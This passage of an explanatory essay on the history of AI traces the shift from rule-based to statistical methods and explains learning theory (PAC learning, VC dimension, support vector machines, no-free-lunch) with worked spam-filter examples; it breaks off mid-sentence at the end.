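Suppose someone with a cold says "please send the mail", and the sound fits "nail" better than "mail", by 0.5 to 0.3. (Real acoustic probabilities are far smaller, but only their ratio matters.) The products are about 0.0037 for "mail" and 0.000016 for "nail", so the computer writes "mail", even though nobody has told it that people send mail and hammer nails.

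The method needs a great deal of text, which was hard to find in the 1970s. IBM's best source was a set of documents, amounting to 100 million machine-readable words, that it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. By 1984 the group had a system that could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary if the speaker paused between words and had first trained the system on their own voice. Jelinek writes that it ran in essentially real time, as he had promised his managers, but according to Communications of the ACM, a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work.

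Jelinek was less hostile to grammar than suggested by his often-quoted joke that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. According to Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010), his favourite adjective for word-counting models was "moronic", and he meant it as a challenge to do better. In 1987 his group commissioned a large collection of sentences with their grammar marked by hand, hoping to learn a grammatical model from it. The group had also tried adding parts of speech to the trigrams, which didn't help. The researchers gave up on hand-written grammar because they couldn't make it beat counting, not because they believed language has no grammar.

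### Translation without French

In 1987 the group began working on translation from French to English, although none of them spoke French. They used almost the same formula. Given a French sentence F, the computer looks for the English sentence E with the largest value of P(F given E) × P(E). P(F given E) is higher when E matches the French, and P(E) is higher when E reads like English. The group trained the system on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in both languages.

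In 1988 a conference rejected their first results on statistical translation. The anonymous reviewer wrote that experts had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". Speech recognition had never provoked quite this reaction. Green (2026), reviewing *Divination Engines*, a history of language processing by the media scholar Xiaochang Li, takes up Li's explanation that speech recognition had an "alibi of acoustics". Linguists could regard it as signal processing and continue their own work. Translation was the task on which computational linguistics had been founded, and it seemed to require a grasp of meaning, so it was awkward that statistical methods worked at all. By about 1992 these methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar.

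### Probability that people can read

Probability entered AI itself separately, through the work of Judea Pearl at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some expert systems had attached degrees of confidence to their conclusions, but calculated these by fairly arbitrary rules. Pearl's *Bayesian networks*, which he set out in a 1988 book, followed the rules of probability theory. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box stands for a question about the world and arrows connect the boxes that bear directly on each other, usually from cause to effect. Each box has a small table of probabilities, which depend only on the boxes whose arrows point to it.

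McDermott's empty soda cup gives a simple example. One box represents how the cup became empty, and an arrow runs from it to a second box, which represents whether the floor is sticky. Suppose people drink 95% of sodas and spill 5%, and the floor is sticky after 80% of spills but only 2% of the time otherwise. The probability that the soda was drunk and the floor is sticky is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, and the probability that it was spilled and the floor is sticky is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Finding a sticky floor therefore raises the probability of a spill from 5% to 0.04 / 0.059, or about 68%. If a child also dropped an ice lolly on the same spot, that could explain the stickiness, and a network with a box for ice lollies would lower the probability of a spill again. This revision takes only ordinary arithmetic, whereas the logicians of 1980 had to invent new logics so that a program could take back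 a conclusion.

The arrows also greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰ possible combinations of answers, so a full table would need about a million probabilities. If each question depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 20 × 8 = 160.

Bayesian networks kept much of what people liked about logic-based AI. An expert can draw the arrows, and anyone who doubts a conclusion can follow them back to the evidence and dispute a particular number. So the move to probability did not in itself require giving up explanations. In IBM's models, by contrast, no weight corresponds to an identifiable piece of knowledge, and Pearl later dismissed that style of work as curve fitting. Stuart Russell, quoted by Communications of the ACM, compares what Pearl did for probability with what George Boole did for logic, and says that leading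 researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted his approach within a few years. Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, first published in 1995, introduced undergraduates around the world to the new approach.

### How neural networks left AI and came back

Neural networks are older than the name "artificial intelligence". In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the Mark I Perceptron with money from the US Navy. It had a 400-pixel camera, eight outputs and 512 weights, which electric motors adjusted by turning dials. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single layer of adjustable weights can't represent certain patterns. One example is the rule that a message is spam if it contains exactly one of two words, which the weighted-sum spam filter couldn't learn.

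A second layer removes the difficulty. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 or 0 depending on whether each word is present, and put two units between them and the score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5

The score is −0.5 with neither word, 0.5 with one, and 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 with both, as required. These weights are easy to choose by hand but hard to get a machine to find, because any weight in either layer could be responsible for a wrong score.

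*Backpropagation* calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose the network gives a message too low a score. If h₂ is active, raising the weight between a word in that message and h₂ by 0.01 would raise h₂ by 0.01. Because h₂ is multiplied by −2 in the score, the score would fall by 0.02, so that weight should be lowered slightly. The procedure works backwards from the output, calculates the effect of every weight in one pass, adjusts them all slightly and moves on to the next example. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in a 1986 article in *Nature*.

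They were not the first to find it. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between the two camps, lists earlier versions, including one by Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, a year after Minsky and Papert's book. Mathematical difficulty therefore can't be the whole reason the method took sixteen more years to catch on. The computers of 1970 could not have done much with it.

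Part of the reason was who controlled the field. Cardon and colleagues report that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of ARPA and US Air Force funding for AI research between 1964 and 1974, along with scarce time on large computers. This circle favoured symbolic methods. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and funding for neural networks dried up. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences, on the grounds that learning programs that started from random networks had never succeeded.

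The people who revived neural networks came mostly from outside AI. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and others were physicists or electrical engineers. Hinton had a doctorate in AI, but he soon left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun trained a network on 9,298 handwritten digits from US postal codes, and by 1996 a successor to that system was reading cheques in commercial machines.

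Interest in neural networks faded again from about 1995 to 2007, when conferences turned down papers on them and few institutions funded the research. A French vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when LeCun visited his laboratory, somebody had to volunteer to have lunch with him. Most of the field preferred *support vector machines*, a method from 1992 that worked very well on small datasets. According to the same researcher, LeCun regularly told his critics that there wasn't enough data.

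The web supplied millions of photographs, and thousands of workers hired through an online marketplace labelled some 14 million of them for ImageNet, a collection begun by Fei-Fei Li. In 2009 researchers showed that graphics chips designed for video games could train a neural network up to 70 times faster. That summer Geoffrey Hinton and two students took neural networks to Microsoft and within months matched a speech system the company had worked on for over ten years. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, AlexNet, failed to include the right label in its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team. When Krizhevsky presented the result, somebody reportedly asked Yann LeCun whether the network was fundamentally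 different from what he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun was delighted to answer that it was exactly the same.

Cardon and colleagues also counted citations, and found that neural networks overtook symbolic AI in the mid-1990s, just as the lean years began. Their count compares only these two, and its search terms leave out support vector machines, Bayesian networks and the *hidden Markov models* that IBM's group used to model sound. Neural networks could therefore overtake symbolic AI while losing to other statistical methods.

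### Money, machines and scores

The expert-systems crash made room for statistical methods. Total attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999, and grants became harder to get. AI companies had been selling expensive workstations built for the programming language Lisp, and they lost their customers when cheaper personal computers became good enough. Falling prices also let people outside the favoured departments train models without a share of a military research budget.

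Funders had also grown wary of being fooled. John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, chaired a committee whose 1966 report led to cuts in funding for machine translation, and a letter he published in 1969 did similar damage to speech recognition. He thought that both fields relied on impressive demonstrations. According to Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, the DARPA manager Charles Wayne revived funding in the mid-1980s with a plan to test everything, which was proof against "glamour and deceit". No other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

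The arrangement became known as the *common task method*. The organisers give every team the same problem and training data, keep the test examples hidden, and score all the entries by one formula. A funder can then see who is ahead without understanding how any of the systems work. DARPA also ran joint workshops on speech and language from 1989 to 1994, where linguists saw IBM's results. Bob Moore, a computational linguist, had heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and felt sure that Jelinek's approach "could not possibly be useful". In *Remembering Fred Jelinek* (Chelba, 2010), Moore describes changing his mind over years of such meetings and eventually using statistical methods in his own research.

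Some logicians converted to statistics, but to a large extent a different community developed alongside them and later took on the name "AI". Many of the people who brought about the change did not call their work AI. IBM's speech group didn't, and until the 2010s neural network specialists usually preferred "machine learning", partly because "AI" had become an embarrassing label. When the main European AI conference invited machine-learning researchers onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested.

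### Did the methods win, or did the test change?

The simplest explanation is that statistical methods worked better, but Li's history, *Divination Engines* (University of Minnesota, 2026), supports a less flattering one. According to Green, it shows that the special advantage of statistical systems was less that they were the most effective than that they were "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively". In the abstract of a talk on the book, Li writes that AI was "narrowly redefined" as large-scale pattern recognition, with prediction ranked above explanation.

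The names of the two speech projects of the early 1970s fit this account: ARPA funded speech *understanding*, while IBM worked on speech *recognition*. A recognition system succeeds if it transcribes the words correctly, even if it can't answer the simplest question about them. Jelinek's group at IBM also introduced *perplexity*, the standard measure of how hard a recognition task is. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the computer has to choose between at each step. IBM's first artificial test language had a perplexity of about 7, while ARPA's had a perplexity of only 2. ARPA declared its project a success because it had met its goals. Both groups could report progress because each had chosen its own test.

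Kenneth Church, who took part in the statistical revival, says openly in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that he and his allies switched to easier problems. He recalls that the field had been "banging its head" on problems that seemed to need full human understanding. They proposed to pick "low hanging fruit" instead, such as labelling each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. They wanted only to have their approach included, but within twenty years it had left hardly any room for others. Church worries that students no longer learn the objections to it, including Pierce's complaint that a score is hard to interpret. For example, a system may get 95% of words right in a quiet room and do much worse on a noisy street.

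But a change of test explains which problems people worked on better than it explains who won. Both camps wanted accurate transcripts and translations, and the statistical systems produced better ones. The postal service needed to read postcodes, however researchers defined intelligence. The ImageNet contest is a particularly clear example, because AlexNet beat programs that specialists had refined for years, under rules that those specialists had accepted and nobody had designed to favour neural networks. Moore had strong professional reasons to resist, but he came round. The statistical methods seem to have won on tasks like these. They mostly did not compete at that time on explanation or on the kind of common-sense reasoning McCarthy wanted, because the shared tests did not measure those things.

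Church noted that the study of language had switched between data and theory roughly every twenty years, and he suggested, with a question mark, that the 2010s might bring a return to theory. He was right that researchers would exhaust what they could do by counting short sequences of words. But AlexNet appeared a year after his paper, and the field moved on to methods that used even more data and even less linguistics.

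### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, known for his work on learning by trial and error, drew a general lesson from this history. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress levels off. Eventually someone overtakes them with a general method, such as search or learning, that can use however much computing is available. The general method wins in the long run because computing keeps getting cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because it suggests that much careful work on how people think did not matter in the end.

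Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who formerly ran MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had only moved to a different part of the work. Networks such as AlexNet are *convolutional*, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a cat in the left corner sets off the same response as a cat in the right. Someone who knew about images designed that in, and people also labelled the photographs. Brooks also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate, a trend Sutton's argument depends on.

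Sutton's essay had allowed for convolution as one of the few assumptions worth keeping, so the two differ less than their titles suggest. The IBM story partly supports both. Counting beat the linguists' rules, but the system also relied on a dictionary of pronunciations, and people had to decide that two words of context were enough. General assumptions about what to build in seem to last longer than detailed knowledge of the subject.

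Sutton's rule may be good advice about what to avoid, but it doesn't help much in choosing among general methods beforehand. In the 1990s, for example, many researchers had high hopes for *genetic algorithms*, which generate many candidate solutions, keep the better ones and recombine them. These algorithms are very general and can use any amount of computing, yet they never took over the field.

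### How much did theory matter?

Information theory guided IBM's researchers. Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in the field, and Jelinek says it was no wonder that they immediately saw speech as a noisy channel. Pearl drew on probability theory. Neither Pearl nor the IBM researchers needed statistical learning theory. IBM's researchers tested their models on new speech to see whether they worked.

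Theory influenced practice most through support vector machines. These came with mathematical guarantees, which their supporters criticized neural networks for lacking. According to Cardon and colleagues, LeCun's circle repeatedly heard the complaint "it's not convex". Training means adjusting the weights to make the error on the examples as small as possible. In a *convex* problem, the error is shaped like a smooth bowl, so a program that always moves downhill will end up at the lowest point. A neural network's error has many valleys, and the program may stop in a poor one. The guarantee covers only the fit to the training data and doesn't by itself show that the result will hold up on new data, though both sides tended to treat it as a mark of serious work.

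In 2007, after the main machine-learning conference had turned down their papers, the neural-network researchers hired buses to take people to their own session at a Vancouver hotel. There, LeCun asked who was afraid of non-convex functions. He showed results in which neural networks beat support vector machines, and argued that if experiments keep showing something that no theory guarantees, the fault lies with the theory. Five years later AlexNet, a neural network with no such guarantee, won the ImageNet competition by almost eleven percentage points.

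## What did statistical learning theory prove?

A rule that gets every training example right can still be wrong about cases the program has never seen, as the spam filter that memorised its messages showed. How far we can trust the rule on new cases also depends on how many other rules the program could have chosen.

### Counting the bad rules

A hypothetical spam filter looks at 20 yes/no features of each message, such as whether it mentions a lottery, contains a link or comes from a known sender. The filter can use only "and" rules, such as "a message is spam if it mentions a lottery and does not come from a known sender". Each rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, rules. We assume for now that one of these rules is exactly right, that messages arrive independently from one unchanging source, and that the program picks any rule that fits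 all its training messages.

A rule counts as bad here if its true error is more than 5%. A bad rule gets a random message right less than 95% of the time, so the chance that it gets m messages in a row right is less than 0.95ᵐ. For 100 messages, that is about 0.6%. If someone had proposed a single rule in advance, passing this test would be good evidence for it. But with 3.5 billion rules to choose from, as many as 20 million bad ones could fit the 100 messages by luck, and the program cannot tell them from the right one.

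With 500 messages, the chance that a given bad rule fits them all falls to about 7 in a trillion. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that at least one bad rule fits all 500 messages is at most 3.5 billion times 7 in a trillion, or about 2.5%. If none does, every rule that fits has a true error of at most 5%, so the program can pick any of them.

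The same proof, which Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, works for any finite hypothesis class H. Let |H| be the number of rules, ε the highest acceptable true error and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The sum of the chances is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than |H|e^(−εm). This is at most δ when

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

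For the "and" rules, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives (21.97 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 500 examples. The program therefore needs only a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰ (roughly a million) possible messages. The formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling that number adds just 14 examples. Cutting the chance of failure from 5% to one in a million takes only about 216 more examples.

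Now suppose the filter can use any rule for sorting the million messages into spam and harmless. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 such rules, and the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, which is more than there are messages. That number is sufficient but not necessary, and a program that had seen nearly every message would need fewer. But the training data don't help the program classify a message it hasn't seen, because exactly half of the rules that fit the data label that message spam and half label it harmless. The "no-free-lunch" theorems generalise this point. A program can learn from a sample only if something excludes most of the possible rules beforehand.

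The rules that remain don't have to be simple. Any list of 3.5 billion rules would give the same bound, however complicated the rules were, as long as someone fixed the list before seeing the data. Judea Pearl, who later developed Bayesian networks, noticed this in 1978. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) quotes his remark that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis".

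Real mail includes mislabelled messages, and perhaps no "and" rule is exactly right. The argument still works but needs more data. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) derives a version in which the chance that at least one rule's training error differs from its true error by ε or more is at most 2|H|e^(−2mε²). For the "and" rules, about 5,100 examples are enough to be 95% sure that every rule's training error is within five percentage points of its true error. The program can then pick the rule with the fewest training errors. That rule's true error is at most ten points above the lowest in the class, because at worst its training error is five points too low and the best rule's is five points too high.

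### Probably approximately correct

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant wanted a theory of what can and can't be learned, like the one Turing and others had developed for what can be computed. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) defined a class of rules as learnable if a single algorithm can learn any rule in it, whatever the distribution of examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce an answer with an error of at most ε. Others later named this definition *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning.

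Valiant also required the algorithm to be efficient, meaning that the number of steps may grow only as a polynomial in the number of features, the size of the rule, 1/ε and 1/δ. Going from 20 features to 40 multiplies the work by four if it grows with the square of the number of features, but by about a million if it doubles with every added feature. The counting argument doesn't cover running time, because it is based on the assumption that the program can find a rule that fits. A computer could try all 3.5 billion "and" rules over 20 features, but not the roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ over 100 features.

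Valiant's method for learning "and" rules is simple. The program starts with all 40 possible conditions, including "mentions a lottery" and "does not mention a lottery". Whenever it sees a spam message, it deletes every condition that the message violates. The first spam message removes 20 conditions, and later ones remove any remaining conditions they violate. All spam satisfies the conditions in the true rule, so the program never deletes those, and its only mistakes are to let some spam through. In Valiant's illustration, a robot that can recognise elephants by a similar kind of rule can teach other robots by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears.

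Valiant uses an urn of marbles to explain how such a guarantee can hold without any knowledge of the distribution. Suppose the urn holds ten types of marble in unknown proportions, and we want to be 99% sure that the types we haven't drawn make up less than 1% of it. By his formula, about 2,900 draws are enough, whatever the proportions. The draws may well miss a very rare type, but such a type adds little to the undrawn share. Likewise, a kind of message that almost never turns up in training will almost never turn up later.

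This gives a new way to look at the qualification problem and McCarthy's river crossing. A PAC learner doesn't need a list of everything that might stop the boat. If one river in 10,000 has a fence down the middle, ignoring fences adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. Valiant concluded that "descriptions of all possible worlds are not necessary", and suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless. That suggestion seems to go too far, because people who design nuclear plants want to reason about failures that have never happened. A low average error also doesn't rule out a rare mistake as serious as a meltdown.

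Valiant kept logic in his theory, representing concepts as propositional formulas, partly because the most famous expert systems used essentially nothing stronger. The theory began as an account of how a machine could learn the kind of rule that knowledge engineers were writing by hand.

### When there are infinitely many rules

The weighted-sum spam filter can choose from infinitely many rules, so the formula with ln|H| is useless for it. But an infinite class isn't necessarily hard to learn. Blumer and colleagues give the example of a man of "medium build", defined as weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and standing between 5'4" and 6'0". On a chart of weight against height, this definition is a rectangle. A learner that doesn't know the limits sees a random sample of men, each labelled as medium build or not, and draws the tightest rectangle around the men labelled medium build.

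The learned rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the only errors are in the gap between them. We can draw a strip along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to contain 1.25% of all men. If at least one man in the sample falls in each strip, the gap lies within the four strips and the error is at most 5%. The chance that m men all miss a particular strip is at most 0.9875ᵐ, and the chance that they miss at least one of the four is at most four times that. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible rectangles, and with 351 men it is below 5%.

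This argument works only for rectangles. Two Soviet mathematicians, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, had already found a general argument, published in 1971. They noticed that an infinite class can label a finite set of examples in only finitely many ways. With yes/no labels, m examples have 2ᵐ possible labellings, and many classes can produce only a small share of them.

For example, a straight line in a plane can label the points on one side as spam and the points on the other as harmless. Three points that don't lie on one line have eight possible labellings, and lines can produce all of them, because a line can leave all three points on one side or separate any one from the other two. Mathematicians say that lines *shatter* the three points.

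Any four points in a plane can be divided into two groups that no straight line separates. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from those three. If the points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. On a square, this division corresponds to the rule that exactly one of two words must appear, which the weighted-sum filter couldn't represent.

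The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set of points that it can shatter, so for lines in a plane it is 3. Blumer and colleagues note that in n dimensions it is n + 1. A weighted-sum filter with a vocabulary of 5,000 words therefore has a VC dimension of 5,001. But the VC dimension doesn't always match the number of adjustable weights. Sterkenburg gives the standard counterexample, a class of sine waves with only one adjustable number, the frequency. With a high enough frequency, the wave can produce every labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points, so the VC dimension is infinite.

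Once there are more examples than the VC dimension, the number of labellings grows much more slowly than 2ᵐ. Lines can label 100 points in at most 166,751 ways, out of about 10³⁰. Vapnik and Chervonenkis could therefore count labellings instead of rules. But a rule's true error also depends on points outside the sample, so they imagined a second sample of the same size. A rule that fits the real sample well but has a high true error would probably do much worse on the imaginary one. The two samples together contain only 2m points, which the class can label in a finite number of ways, so the earlier argument about the sum of chances works.

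In the 1980s, Blumer and colleagues connected this result to Valiant's definition. They proved that, leaving aside computing time and some technical conditions, a class of yes/no rules is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. An example shows why a class with infinite dimension can't be learned. Suppose the class can shatter 1,000 equally likely points, and the learner sees 500 examples. At least 500 points remain unseen. The class contains rules for every way of labelling them, so any guess about an unseen point is wrong for half of the possible rules. Averaged over those rules, the error is at least 25%. The same argument applies to a sample of any size, because a class with infinite VC dimension can always shatter a set twice as large.

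The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the VC dimension, but the proved bounds are loose because they have to cover the worst distribution and the worst rule in the class. For lines in a plane, with ε and δ at 0.05, the formula of Blumer and colleagues gives about 3,850 examples. For the filter with 5,000 words it gives about 6.4 million, so someone with 10,000 labelled messages would have no guarantee, however well the filter worked. The gap is wider still for large neural networks.

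### Building a machine from the theory

The bounds can be used to choose between hypothesis classes. In a typical bound, the true error is at most the training error plus a penalty, which grows with the VC dimension and shrinks as the sample gets larger. A richer class fits the examples better but has a higher penalty. Vapnik's principle of *structural risk minimisation* is to arrange classes in order, each containing the one before, and choose the rule with the lowest total of training error and penalty. In an invented example, straight lines have a training error of 12% and a penalty of 4%, quadratic curves 5% and 6%, and cubic curves 4% and 10%. The totals are 16%, 11% and 14%, so the program should use a quadratic curve, even though a cubic one fits the examples better.

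*Support vector machines* apply this idea to straight lines and their equivalents in higher dimensions. When many lines separate the spam from the harmless messages, the machine chooses the one with the widest *margin*, the distance from the line to the nearest example. Wide margins reduce the VC dimension. If all the data lie within a distance R of some centre and every example is at least ρ from the line, the dimension is at most about 4R²/ρ² + 1. If R is 10 and ρ is 2, the limit is about 101, even if each example has a million features.

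So the designer can add features. The rule about exactly one of two words becomes easy with the product x₁x₂ as a third feature, because the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 is positive only when one word is present without the other. But for an image of 256 pixels, there are about 10¹⁶ products of up to seven pixels, too many to write down. In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) avoid writing them down by using a method from 1992. Placing the line requires only a measure of similarity for each pair of images, which the machine can calculate from the original pixels with one short formula.

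The position of the line depends on a few examples, mostly those nearest to it, known as *support vectors*. This leads to a second guarantee. Suppose the classes can be separated perfectly and the machine is retrained without one of the examples. Unless that example was a support vector, the line stays where it was and classifies the missing example correctly. The expected error is therefore at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples, however many features there are.

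Cortes and Vapnik tested the machine on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, with 7,300 images for training and 2,000 for testing:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| People | 2.5% |
| Support vector machine, products of up to 7 pixels | 4.3% |
| Support vector machine, products of up to 3 pixels | 4.4% |
| LeCun's five-layer neural network | 5.1% |
| Best two-layer neural network | 6.6% |
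| Support vector machine, single pixels only | 12.0% |
| Decision trees | 16–17% |

Going from products of three pixels to products of seven multiplied the number of features by about ten billion and left the error almost unchanged. Anyone who judged the risk by the number of features would have expected many more errors. In a second test, with 60,000 training images, the machine had an error rate of 1.1%. The organisers of that comparison found this remarkable because the machine had no built-in information about the geometry of images. It would have done as well if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the same way. In the postal test, however, the researchers had centred and straightened the digits first. According to a tutorial by Burges, others soon used support vector machines to identify speakers, find faces in photographs and sort texts by topic.

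Support vector machines are probably the best example of the theory guiding design, although the guidance was less strict than it looks. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that the standard margin bound holds only if the margin is known before seeing the data, but in practice the margin is a result of training. They add that many people in machine learning aren't aware of this problem. From 1998, theorists worked out bounds that allow for "lucky" samples, such as those with a wide margin, but by then engineers had been using the machines for years.

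### What the guarantees assume

All these results assume that the data are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.). The distribution can be anything, but the training examples and the new cases must all be drawn independently from the same one. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think this assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits collected from many people. It is badly wrong in the search for new drugs, because laboratory tests are expensive and chemists test only carefully selected compounds. Repetition also breaks the assumption. If 480 of 500 training messages are copies of one newsletter, the program has in effect seen hardly more than 20 examples.

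Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. A spam filter with a true error of 2% might let a few advertisements through, or it might delete job offers. The designer can weight some mistakes more heavily than others. Similar theorems then apply to the weighted total, but they don't help the designer choose the weights.

The theory's guarantees are also relative to a given hypothesis class. If the best rule in the class is wrong 40% of the time, a program that is wrong 42% of the time has learned the class very well. Sterkenburg regards this as the main qualification to any claim that the theory justifies a learning method. Because a method is only as good as its class, people have to balance the theoretical advantage of small classes against what they already know about the problem.

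The *nearest-neighbour* method doesn't require choosing a class. It gives each new case the majority label of the k most similar training examples. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that if k grows with the sample, but more slowly, the error approaches the lowest possible for every distribution. However, no sample size guarantees an error close to that minimum for all distributions, and the improvement can be arbitrarily slow, so someone with a million examples can't conclude from Stone's theorem that the method has begun to work.

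Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee describes only how often the procedure succeeds across possible random samples. With δ at 5%, up to one sample in 20 may mislead the program, and the owner of a particular filter can't tell from the theorem whether it was trained on one of those samples.

### Enough data but not enough time

Some classes need few examples but a lot of computing. For example, the filter could use rules that join two "and" rules with an "or", such as "(lottery and link) or (prize and unknown sender)". By the counting formula, about 940 examples are enough. But Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* reports a proof from 1988 that learning such rules is *NP-hard* if the program must give its answer in the same form. A method whose running time stayed manageable as the number of features grew could also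 be used to solve a huge family of other problems, for which researchers have long sought such a method without success.

Rewriting the rules in another form makes the computation easy. The example rule is equivalent to "(lottery or prize) and (lottery or unknown sender) and (link or prize) and (link or unknown sender)". Every rule of the original kind can be rewritten as a list of conditions that each mention at most two features. With 20 features there are at most 820 such conditions, and Valiant's method of deleting the ones that spam violates works quickly. The new class of rules is much larger, however, so the formula now gives about 11,400 examples instead of 940. Kearns and Valiant see this effect of rewriting as a limited but provable confirmation of an old rule of thumb in AI, that it matters how a program represents what it knows.

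Rewriting the answer in another form doesn't always help. Kearns and Valiant's main result, which comes from cryptography, covers every form in which a program could usefully give its answer. In a *public-key* code such as RSA, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a secret key can read it. An eavesdropper can therefore make as many labelled examples of the decoding rule as they like, by encrypting messages and pairing each coded text with the original. If a program of 100,000 bits can decode messages, there are at most 2 to the power of 100,000 rules to consider. By the formula, about 1.4 million examples are enough to pin down the rule, and a computer can easily produce that many. If the eavesdropper could also find the rule efficiently, the code would be worthless.

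Kearns and Valiant refined this argument to cover quite simple classes, including logical formulas, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, and simplified neural networks with only a few layers. An efficient algorithm that could learn any of these classes, even slightly better than guessing, would break RSA. If someone found an efficient attack on RSA, this reason to think the learning problems are hard would disappear. The result is also about the worst case. The difficult examples are coded messages, which people designed to hide their pattern, and the proof doesn't show that photographs or sentences are as hard. But if the codes are secure, no efficient method can learn every rule a small network can represent, whatever the distribution.

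### How much of intelligence is this?

The theory settled a real question about learning from examples. For anyone who accepts the i.i.d. assumption, it turns familiar advice, such as not to trust a theory that could have explained anything, into quantitative theorems. The limits it proves apply to every learner that gets its information from i.i.d. examples, whether a neural network or a person. It doesn't answer a sceptic who doubts that the future will resemble the past, because the assumption takes that for granted. The theory still counts as progress in explanation, one of the things the founders of AI wanted.

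The theory covers only a small part of what they meant by intelligence, though. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say that machine learning has a "more modest" goal than AI and doesn't try to explain or generate intelligent behaviour. In the spam example, a person had already decided that lotteries and known senders were worth noticing. A program could learn from labelled examples which places are within walking distance, but these theorems don't explain how it could combine that with a fact about a car to plan a trip to the airport. McCarthy wanted programs to use the same fact for many purposes, while a PAC learner only learns a rule for answering a particular question. A robot that acts on its predictions also changes what it sees next, so its later examples no longer come from the distribution it learned from.

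Valiant saw part of this problem. If only simple classes are learnable, he wrote, people can teach complicated concepts only by building them up from simple ones, and a good teacher would have to find, name and order the intermediate steps "in the manner of a programmer". That would bring back much of the knowledge engineer's work. Multilayer neural networks later learned useful intermediate concepts without anyone naming them, and PAC learning theorems don't explain why that was feasible.

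## Where do a learner's starting assumptions come from?

Learning theory leaves the user to decide which rules a program may choose from. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which seem to show that no choice is better than any other.

### Every method is wrong half the time

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorems with an example about oatmeal. On three mornings in a row, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only what it was like on earlier days. There are eight possible histories, from tasty every day to bad every day, and 128 possible methods of guessing, because a method must include a guess for each of seven circumstances (the first morning, the two possible first bowls, and the four possible pairs of bowls). One method is to guess more of the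 same, another is to guess a change, and a third is to guess "tasty" every time.

Each of these methods can be right or wrong on each of the three days, which makes eight possible patterns of right and wrong guesses. Each pattern occurs in exactly one history. For instance, a method is right every day only in the history where each day's bowl matches its guess. So every method makes no wrong guesses in one history, one in three histories, two in another three, and three in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is wrong half the time. The same is true of sorting messages, if we count only unseen messages and average over every possible way of labelling them.

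Wolpert concluded that all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Engineers often choose between methods by *cross-validation*, which means training each one on part of the data and keeping the one that does best on the rest. By Wolpert's argument, keeping the one that does worst would be equally justified.

### Two rules for three points

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in arithmetic modulo 19, which works like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 18. An unknown function f maps each of these 19 numbers to one of the same 19. A learner is told that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit the three points, and they split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0).

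Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so that f(0) = 0. But another rule fits just as well:

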